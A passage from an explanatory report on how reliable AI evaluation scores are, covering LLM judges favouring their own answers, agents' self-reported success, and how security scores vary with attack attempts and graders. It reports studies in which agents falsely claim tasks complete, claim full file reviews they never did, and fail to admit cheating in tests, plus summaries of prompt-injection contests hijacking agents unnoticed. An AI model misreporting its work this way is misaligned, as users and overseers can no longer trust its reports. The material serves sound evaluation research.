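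Differences in leniency would distort a self-graded ranking even more than self-preference. The strictest judge passed 40.4% of the answers and the most lenient passed 72.0%, although they graded the same conversations against the same reference answers. The models' average scores varied about as much, from 33.4% to 62.9%. When each model grades itself, its score also depends on how leniently it grades, so a mediocre model with a lenient standard could easily rank above a good model with a strict one. Correcting only for self-preference would leave most of this problem in place.

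Teja and colleagues therefore scored the eleven models by majority vote. On 400 conversations that two people also graded, the vote matched the human grades 96.0% of the time, and the best single judge matched them 92.5% of the time. The main results table also lists two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which graded their own answers, according to the appendix. Gemini's 86.2% is the highest score in the table, but the best open model's 72.9% came from a different grader, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure ability alone.

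### Grading against a rubric

Narrow yes-or-no criteria might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this with twelve models, each acting as both author and judge. In two of their three benchmarks, a program can determine the right verdict. One tests whether answers follow simple instructions, such as writing without commas. The other, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming problems, and the judge has to decide from the code whether it would pass a particular test.

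They counted false passes, which are outputs that failed a criterion but were passed by the judge. The false-pass rate is one minus specificity. A judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs is divided by its average rate on those of unrelated models, and a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. The last column below shows roughly how many points false passes would add to a model's score if it graded itself on the 5,685 programming tests, before subtracting the points it would lose by wrongly failing good results.

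| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 3% | 6.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 | 1 |

GPT-5 gave correct verdicts 97% of the time overall, yet it passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed. An evaluator who checked only its raw agreement, or its specificity on other models' code, would have missed this. Its self-graded score would have been only about 2 points too high, because its code failed so few tests. Llama 4 Maverick showed much less self-preference but would have inflated its score by about 29 points, because it passed most failures, whoever wrote the code. The self-preference ratio measures bias, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error in a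 published score.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's. This rules out test difficulty as the main explanation, but GPT-5 may still have a blind spot. If it misread a problem when writing the code, it probably misread it in the same way when grading. The results for simple instructions fit this explanation, because spotting a comma takes no special knowledge. Eleven of the twelve ratios for those instructions were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly distinguishable from it.

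The third benchmark, HealthBench, contains medical conversations and criteria that often call for judgement, such as whether the tone is suitable. No program can supply the right verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. Six of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 and four had ratios clearly below it. After adjustment for each judge's leniency, self-grading changed a model's score by between −2.1 and +10.9 points, with an average of +1.4. The largest increase was again for a small model, Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5's score rose by 4.6 points.

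The size of these bonuses depends on the baseline. Weaker judges tended to underrate GPT-5. Also subtracting each model's average across all the judges, as in the matrix method, raises GPT-5's bonus to 8.4 points and lowers Gemma's to 8.5, while the average over the twelve models stays at 1.4. An estimate for a single model is therefore much less certain than an average over many.

### When the grader knows whose answer it is

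Pombal and colleagues also asked nine of the judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, the judges' false-pass ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on simple instructions, where the difference could be chance. Recognition may cause the favouritism, or the judges may have been more inclined to claim work that looked correct to them, so that mistaking a wrong output for a correct one led them both to pass it and to claim it.

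An experiment that assigns authorship labels regardless of the truth can separate these explanations, and Chae and colleagues ran one. Each of their ten models chose 20 of 200 prepared sentences as material for a story, and did so 30 times. The models wrote none of the sentences, so a judge had no writing style to recognise. In a first round, without labels, the judges graded all 300 sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. After adjustment for each judge's severity and each model's skill at choosing, the average self-preference of eight judges was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, which is practically nothing. This average excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. With them included, the estimate was 0.18, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let self-preference vary between judges. Self-preference did vary a good deal,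 so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

In a second round, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated almost equally. They then showed the judge each set twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. The label alone moved the score by 0.43 points, about 7% of the scale's range. The true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for work labelled as another model's.

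The effect was smaller when the models graded research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Chae and colleagues did not test questions with verifiable answers, where a label may matter less.

These results are relevant to self-grades because many self-graded answers are, in effect, labelled as the model's own. When an evaluator asks a model to check its answer in the same conversation, the context shows that the model wrote it. Sending the answer to a fresh copy of the model, without mentioning the author, takes little extra work and removes that cue. The copy still has the same blind spots, though, and the answer is still in a style familiar to it.

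### Graders that were harder on themselves

A model does not always grade itself more generously than an external grader would. For example, a grader that fails to match 0.5 with 1/2 will mark correct answers wrong, including its own. This lack of sensitivity, rather than a bias against its own work, can push a self-graded score below the true one.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026), a study of whether assistants leave out important information when they have stored a user's preferences, used two judges on the same 39,195 items. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, GPT-6 Luna. For every model, it found the required information less often than the other judge, Qwen3.8 Flash, did. The gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, at 20 points (62% of items against 82%), compared with 12 to 18 points for the other models.

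Taken at face value, GPT-5.6 Luna was 2 to 8 points stricter with its own family than with other models. This is good evidence that judges don't always favour their own family. But two judges are too few to show whether GPT-5.6 Luna was unusually strict with GPT-6 Luna or Qwen3.8 Flash was unusually lenient. GPT-5.6 Luna was also grading a related model rather than itself, so the result is only weak evidence of how strict it would be with its own answers.

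The larger studies also found negative self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and a clearly negative value for Llama 3 8B. Some of these differences came from the task, because the same judge could favour itself on one quality, such as completeness, but not on another. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the values are out of date, but Pombal and colleagues later also found a mix of positive and negative values on HealthBench.

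### Whether more computation helps

Since many models can spend more time reasoning before they reply, an evaluator might hope that a longer look would cure a self-grader of its bias. The evidence so far is discouraging. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on the simple-instruction benchmark:

| Judge and effort | Verdicts correct | False-pass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 90% | 1.71 |
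| GPT-5, medium | 91% | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, high | 92% | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 84% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, low | 92% | 1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 92% | 1.63 |

More effort made the judges slightly more accurate, and Claude much more accurate when it went from the default to low effort, but it did not bring the ratio closer to 1. The uncertainty is large, particularly for GPT-5, whose ratio at high effort could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8. The ratio can also rise without the judge falsely passing more of its own answers. False passes may have become rarer for every model's answers, but less so for the judge's own. The extra effort would then make a self-graded score more accurate but comparisons with other models less fair.

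Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points. The two versions trained to reason scored 4.8 and 0.6, so reasoning training had no consistent effect.

Extra computation seems more useful for solving the problem again than for rating an existing answer. Iwase and colleagues cut off each attempt three-quarters of the way through, had the model redo the last quarter, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On the olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. This test ranked correct answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the better of the two self-ratings described above. Across five models and four problem sets, it was the best signal tested in 15 of the 20 combinations.

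The test still falls well short of a reference check. On a set of competition maths problems, the same model returned to its wrong answers 62% of the time. A stable answer can therefore still be wrong, as would be expected if the error comes from a blind spot.

### What to assume about an untested model

If a model has not been tested for self-preference, the most defensible assumption is that this bias adds a few points to its self-graded score. The average was 2.6 points for the eleven models in Teja and colleagues' matrix and 1.4 points for the twelve that Pombal and colleagues tested on HealthBench, with individual models ranging from about −2 to +13. Small models had the largest values in both studies, but other small models showed almost no bias or a negative one. A small model's self-graded score therefore calls for caution, but its size can't be used to correct the score.

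Subtracting 2.6 points, or any other fixed amount, from a self-graded score is unreliable because a particular model may grade its own answers too high or too low, and the direction can change with the task. A wider range reflects this uncertainty better. For the invented model's 92, the values found so far would put the score without self-preference between 79 and 94. Even 79 is 18 points above the security score of 61, so self-preference of the size seen in these studies would not close the gap by itself.

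That range accounts only for self-preference, not for the model's general leniency, which varied by more than 30 points between graders in the matrix study, or for mistakes that every available grader would miss. The range may also not hold for a judge without a reference answer, such as the invented model, because the judges in the matrix study had one. All of these studies graded answers, and an agent's claim to have finished a task may be wrong in other ways.

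## How often an agent's report of its own success is true

An agent's report that it has finished a task differs from a grade on a written answer because the result is in a file, a database or a running program, not in the text. The report may be wrong because the agent misread an error message, looked in the wrong file or never checked the result.

If an evaluator counts "task complete" messages as successes, the score depends on three shares. Let s be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, a the share of those successes that it reports, and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. Then

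self-reported success rate = s × a + (1 − s) × f

The second term is false success, a report that a task is done when a reference check shows that it is not. Its effect on the score depends on how often the agent fails. The invented model in the earlier example passed all its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which raised its score from 80 to 92. An agent that reported on its tasks in the same way but completed only 20% of them would score 68 instead of 20. A published false-success rate is therefore hard to use without knowing whether it is a share of failures, of claims of success or of all runs.

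### Claimed and verified success in software analysis

In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) tested four agent designs with four models on 35 tasks. Each task required the agent to install a code-analysis tool, prepare an open-source project and run the tool on it. To verify a result, a person reran the agent's setup and compared its output files with those from a setup built by hand. Each cell below shows the percentage of tasks the agent claimed to have completed, followed by the percentage that passed this check.

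| Agent design | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73 / 9 | 98 / 6 | 49 / 3 | 93 / 23 | 78 / 10 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100 / 9 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 57 | 87 / 63 | 97 / 37 |
| ExecutionAgent | 30 / 40 | 63 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 86 / 77 | 57 / 57 |
| AnalysisAgent | 77 / 54 | 97 / 75 | 94 / 91 | 97 / 94 | 91 / 79 |

A buyer who saw only the agents' claims would choose Mini-SWE-Agent and rank RAG-Agent well above ExecutionAgent, even though ExecutionAgent completed about six times as many tasks as RAG-Agent. Some agents stopped after the tool displayed its help screen or ran on a toy file instead of the project.

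ExecutionAgent's average claimed and manually checked success rates match only because its errors cancel. It under-reported success with two of the models and over-reported it with the other two. Chance explains some of this, since the claimed rates average three runs and the manual check covered only one. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 the claimed rate hardly varied between runs, so the agent probably completed some tasks without reporting them. Bouzenia and colleagues describe a similar case in which Mini-SWE-Agent analysed a project correctly but misread an outdated status message as a sign that its environment had failed, and never recognised that it had succeeded.

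An agent can often succeed without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and handle objects in a simulated world. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report it in 201 of them. Gemini-3.1-Pro left only four successes unreported. Counting only reported successes would roughly halve InternVL3.5-38B's measured success rate and barely change Gemini-3.1-Pro's.

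Bouzenia and colleagues designed their own agent, AnalysisAgent. When it claims to be done, a separate call to the same model reviews a summary of the evidence and can send the agent back to work. In a single run with DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent claimed success on 34 of the 35 tasks, and 31 passed the manual check. Without the reviewer, it claimed 27 and 24 passed. With Gemini-3-Flash as the reviewer, it claimed 31 and 28 passed. The agent finished more tasks with a reviewer, but if it claimed every task that it completed, each version made three false claims. The share of failed tasks that it claimed as successes would then have risen from 3 in 11 without a reviewer to 3 in 4 with the DeepSeek reviewer.

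### False success and the judges that missed it

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. An agent can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately tests whether the apps are in the right state. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

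These figures leave out runs that ended without a status. They also leave out two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

The other benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service and was used to test newer models. Its agents don't report a status, so Advani searched their closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" and for admissions such as "I cannot". A message counted as a false success if it included a claim of a completed action and no admission. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200. By this measure, 616 of 1,730 failures (36%) were false successes. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks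 of whether it had.

The effect on a score would be smaller than these shares suggest, because the agents succeeded in most runs (8,146 of 9,876). If they reported every success, the 616 false reports of success would raise the success rate from 82.5% to 88.7%.

Agents falsely claimed success in just under half of their failures on the airline and retail tasks but in only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. An independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such a check and may differ in other ways.

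*CodeActionBench* (2026) provides a more recent comparison, from robot control. Agents write code to move a simulated robot and then state whether they succeeded, and a program checks the result. Each of three agents made 75 attempts. The one using OpenAI's Astra succeeded 55 times and claimed 57 successes. The other two used Claude Opus models. One succeeded 37 times and claimed 49 successes, and the other succeeded 34 times and claimed 41. A score based on claims would be about 3 percentage points too high for Astra and 16 and 9 points too high for the others. All three agents usually recognised their successes, and most of their errors were failed attempts that they reported as successes.

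An outside judge can also mistake a false success for a real one. Advani tested five models as judges on τ²-bench with five different prompts, and measured how often a judge rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. Any grader that relies on the closing message can make these errors, even without self-preference.

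The logs contained useful evidence. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases, trained on runs with known outcomes, scored about 0.83 on new tasks. Its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so it would need new labelled examples for each use.

Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, where they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. Every run had therefore failed, and a judge that correctly called all of them failures would score 0.5.

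### Claims about work that the agent never did

A report can be false even if the result is right, because the agent may describe work it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection and to say how they had scoped the review. The five scenarios included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so a complete review was feasible.

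The researchers used the log of each run to determine which files the agent had opened. They generously counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. A Claude model then compared the agent's final message and report with this record. It classified each incomplete review by whether the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it. The table counts the first two categories together as misleading.

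| Model | Reviews that missed a file | Of these: claimed full coverage | Of these: silent about the gap | Of these: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
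| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 80% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused three of the scenarios and had 40. The last two columns show that Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, so it looks honest under a definition that counts only explicit claims.

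The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed 77%, but they at least warned their users.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made reviews more complete, but of those that still missed a file, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore show that current models can misreport their work in this way, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

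Agents may also leave out how they got a result. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to break the rules in its tests, the models did not consistently admit the attempts and called them wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026).

### Whether the evidence is in view

The agents in Smyth's study could see the record of their own actions, whereas other agents have to judge results they cannot see. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much this matters. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups, and a simulator it could not access counted the signups after each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes left signups unchanged or reduced them.

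The experiment varied who decided whether to keep a change. In one version, the agent itself decided. In another, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the latest edits and its own past verdicts, and it was told to reject a change unless there was evidence for it. Park and Choi then repeated the test on a task with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The table gives the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement.

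| Who decided | Hidden signup count | Requirements visible on the page |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 50% |
| A separate model | 44% | 0% |

On the signup task, the separate judge accepted 40% of the useless or harmful changes and rejected 38% of the good ones. For example, it approved a new banner and list of benefits that made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23. The same judge made no errors once it could compare the page with a list of requirements, so its earlier errors came mainly from a lack of information rather than a lack of competence.

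The agent's verdict stayed poor because the rule counted any change the agent made and justified as progress. After the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the text, and each edit counted. The result shows that an unsupported claim is a bad test of progress, but the agent might have judged correctly if it had been made to check the page against the list. The experiment was also small, with one agent model and three repetitions of six cycles for each version.

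Agents can claim success even when they have already received evidence that they failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed episodes and Codex in 71%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Telling the agents when individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed episodes in which they claimed completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds.

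### Proof-writing agents that reported accurately

The best evidence for trusting self-reports comes from mathematics. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had nine models write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. Each model attempted 341 problems and was supposed to end each attempt by reporting "solved" or "unsolved". The researchers then copied each proof into a clean workspace and checked it there.

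Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 (99.7%) matched the independent check. All ten errors were false claims of success. Another 100 runs had no final report, 98 of them from Claude Fable 5. Easy problems don't explain the high match rate, since 1,369 runs failed. Even if all 100 runs without a report were failures, the agents falsely claimed success in less than 1% of the failed runs that had a report. The comparable rate on AppWorld was 75.8%.

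If anything, the test's rules encouraged false claims. A run ended immediately when the agent reported "solved", but the software normally rejected a report of "unsolved" if the agent had used less than a tenth of its budget. An agent that tended to give up early could have stopped sooner by falsely claiming success, but agents hardly ever did this.

Several of the newer models also appear in Smyth's study, so model age alone does not explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol made one false claim in 341 reports on its proofs, but 56 of its 59 incomplete file reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 made no false claims about its proofs but falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 61 incomplete reviews. The agent software also differed between the studies, so the task may not be the only cause.

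A likely explanation is that the agents could run Lean before they reported. They had one tool for testing pieces of a proof and another for building the whole submission, and they were instructed to compile their work. In a smaller set of repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both models used the build tool in every run. An agent whose proof did not compile would have seen the error message.

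The paper fits this explanation but does not test it. When Arnal and colleagues removed both Lean tools, Sol solved 4 of 72 problems instead of 43 or 44, and Gemini solved 1 instead of 36 to 38. This shows that the agents needed the checker to write correct proofs. The researchers give no figures for the accuracy of self-reports without the tools, so we can't tell whether the agents also needed the checker to report honestly. Those runs would make a good test because nearly all of them failed, and in each failure the agent could have falsely claimed success.

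Running the checker would not prevent every error either. A proof could compile and still fail the final check, which also verified that the agent had not altered the theorem or relied on forbidden assumptions. This may explain some of the ten false claims.

### Conditions for an accurate self-report

The accurate reports in *AutoformBench* came from tasks in which a program could decide whether the agent had succeeded, the agent could run nearly the same check on its finished work, and the agent had a clear way to report failure. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is not known which are necessary. The other results suggest no single condition is enough. Agents on AppWorld could report failure but usually claimed success instead, and the robot agents had images of the result but often ignored what the images showed.

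A developer who wants accurate reports from an agent can require it to check the whole task after its last change and attach the check's output. An evaluator should count missing reports separately and compare a random sample of the claims, including claims of failure, with a reference check. If the agent can run a decisive check, the evaluator usually can too, and can take the score from that check instead of from the agent's report.

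## What an external security score measures and how it errs

A security score depends on the attacker as well as the system. The invented model would face the same 1,000 questions in every run of the test, but an attacker can change approach and try again. One system can therefore get very different scores depending on which attacks the testers use, how many attempts they make and what they count as a breach. The judge can also be wrong about whether an attack worked.

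### One attempt or many

Suppose a system resists each attempt with probability q, independently of the others. It then resists all k attempts with probability qᵏ. If q is 0.95, the system scores 95 when testers make one attempt, and about 60 when they make ten and count a single success as a breach.

| Resists a single attempt | Score, 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 50 attempts |
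|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 61 |
| 95% | 95 | 77 | 60 | 46 | 8 |
| 61% | 61 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A security score of 61 could describe a system tested with one attempt per attack, where each attempt had a 39% chance of succeeding, or one tested with 50 attempts per attack, where each had a 1% chance. The invented model's table omits the number of attempts per attack, so a reader cannot tell which is true.

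In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's AI safety tests, used both kinds of rate. For requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, it gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. That chance is 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological test for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% on the chemical test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, the tracker gives the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. This ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch.

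Neon's 5.7% and Argon's 2.3% would not be comparable even if they had the same subject, because Neon's rate is per attempt and Argon's covers 15 attacks. Over 15 independent attempts, a 5.7% rate would grow to about 59%. Conversely, if one success in 15 equally strong and independent attacks counts as compromise, Argon's rate is less than 0.2% per attack and Nemotron's is about 17%. Argon and Nemotron would then score 98 and 6 for security over 15 attacks, but 99.8 and 83 for a single attack.

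Real attempts are rarely independent. A system might always resist 95 of 100 attacks and always give way to the other five. Repeating the attacks would then leave its score at 95. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Agents repeatedly attempted 35 simulated workplace tasks, most of which included some form of attack. Across nine models, the agents passed 72% of single runs, and the estimated chance of passing all five of five runs was 60%. Independent runs with the same pass rate would have given 20%. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task.

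Extra attempts may still be harmful. The repeated runs all used the same planted material, whereas a real attacker can learn from a failed attempt and try something else. An evaluator who wants a score for ten attempts should make ten attempts, because the formula's estimate may be far too high or far too low.

Results can also look contradictory when they count different things. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a public contest to break 50 agents, Zou reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true if the 100% means that an attack eventually succeeded for every agent, or for every goal. A security score based on that count would be 0 out of 100, while one based on chats would be 96.

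### The choice of attacks and the definition of a breach

Security scores also depend on whether the attacks were fixed in advance. VentureBeat compares two published prompt injection results, a robustness score of 0.963 and an attack success rate of 31.5%, which would be about 96 and 69 on a common 100-point scale. This gap shows little about which system is safer, because the tests were different. The 0.963 comes from known attacks on one part of a system. Anthropic's lower score comes from a harder test, in which the 31.5% is a rate per attempt in 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted to what the model did.

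NIST recommends adaptive tests of agents because a system that has learned to resist known attacks may still have other weaknesses. Zou estimates that 15% to 50% of successful attacks also work on a different model, so reusing attacks from tests of other models would probably make a new model look more secure than it is.

Changing the type of attack can change how models rank as well as their scores. Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at Cisco, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently under the two types. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in showing that standard tests are inadequate, but the finding is plausible because a model may refuse a request at first and comply later.

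Testers must also decide what counts as a breach. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They tried to hijack agents without the user noticing, and some attacks succeeded against every model. Counting only concealed harmful actions gives fewer breaches than counting all harmful actions, so the same behaviour gets a higher security score.

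Whether a score counts tests or programs can matter just as much. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had models write programs for 307 tasks and ran several security tests on each program. GPT-5's Python programs passed 72.7% of the security tests, but only 34.5% of the programs passed every test. A table could report either figure as the security score. The lower one is usually more relevant to a buyer, since an attacker needs only one weakness.

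### Replacing the judge of the same attacks

Even when the attacks and the definition of a breach are fixed, a grader still has to decide whether each reply is a breach. *When Scanners Lie* tested how much this step matters in Garak, a free program that sends large numbers of attacks to a model and reports how many succeeded. The researchers collected about 23,000 replies from three models across 25 categories of attack. Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, graded the replies, and so did Grok-4.1, a language model with a general rubric.

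The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Some errors were basic. For example, a keyword evaluator could count a refusal as a successful attack because it didn't recognise the wording.

The 5% threshold is low, and the researchers use it only to flag categories for a closer look. Disagreements between judges can also cancel out in a score, as a single grader's errors can. Two judges who disagree on 20 attacks out of 100 may give security scores that differ by as much as 20 points or not at all.

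The paper's figure of up to 33% in either direction is the furthest the attack success rate could move if all the disagreements between Grok-4.1 and another model, GPT-5.2, went the same way. The appendix explains that the researchers took the share of replies on which the two models disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from the attack success rate. They did not observe a change of this size by replacing the judge.

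GPT-5.2 also served as the reference for comparing evaluators. In the 22 flagged categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with it on 72% of replies, and Grok-4.1 agreed on 89%. But Grok-4.1 did worse than Garak's evaluators in four categories, so a language model is not always the better choice. A majority vote of three models reached 88%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone. The highest overall agreement, 89.9%, came from replacing Garak's evaluators in 17 categories and keeping them in the rest.

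The reference, GPT-5.2, is itself a model, so it needs checking too. One of the paper's authors labelled 200 replies, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of the labels. It wrongly reported ten successful attacks and missed four real ones, which would make the security score for that sample 3 points too low. One person's labels are weak evidence for correcting other scores, but they show that the reference was much more accurate than Garak's evaluators.

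### Faults elsewhere in the pipeline

In some tables, "security" means how much a model knows about cybersecurity rather than how well it resists attack. A model could pass an exam on computer crime and still obey instructions hidden in an email. Knowledge tests are useful here mainly because most have answer keys, which make scoring errors easier to find.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight such benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models. They found 15 kinds of fault in the steps between a question and its published score. The table shows some of the largest effects.

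| Choice in the scoring pipeline | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first line break, or let the model finish | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Allow 5 tokens for the answer, or 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Require the whole reply to match the answer, or only its beginning | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Divide correct answers by all questions, or by readable answers only | Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100% |
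| Read the written answer, or compare the probabilities of the options | Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |

A model's score can change even when what the model knows does not. Qwen3.6 scored zero at first because the program cut it off while it was still reasoning. GPT-5.4 failed because the service that ran it rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens, and the benchmark graded the error messages. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, but both were correct, so it got a perfect score when the unreadable ones were left out.

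The same scoring method can help one model and hurt another. Comparing the probabilities of the options raised Gemma-4's score by 41 points but lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same pipeline to every benchmark, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

Replacing the judge made far less difference. The consistent pipeline uses a language model to find each answer and compare it with the key. An independent judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts and produced nearly the same rankings. Such agreement is unsurprising when the judge has an answer key. Judges of attacks often have no key and must decide whether a partly helpful reply does any harm, so this result offers little reassurance about them.

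Technical faults that lower a model's score on a knowledge test probably raise its score on an attack test. An empty reply counts as a wrong answer on a knowledge test, but it contains nothing harmful, so a judge scoring an attack test is likely to count it as resistance. The fault that cut Qwen3.6's score to zero could therefore raise a model's security score towards 100. Berriche and colleagues did not test this. Evaluators can guard against it by counting empty replies and error messages separately.

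### Judges checked against people

Patir and colleagues labelled 307 cases by hand, a set separate from their 307 programming tasks. About half of the cases concerned whether a program worked and half whether it was secure. Three models then judged these cases:

| Judge | Good results that it passed (sensitivity) | Share of its passes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 90.6% |
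| GPT-5 medium | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.5% | 94.2% |

GPT-5 nano, the small model that produced the published scores, did about as well as the two stronger models. Patir and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the question is. On security cases, the judge receives the program, the input used to attack it, a record of the run, and the outcome the attack must not achieve. It only has to decide whether that outcome occurred, so a more capable judge has little to add.

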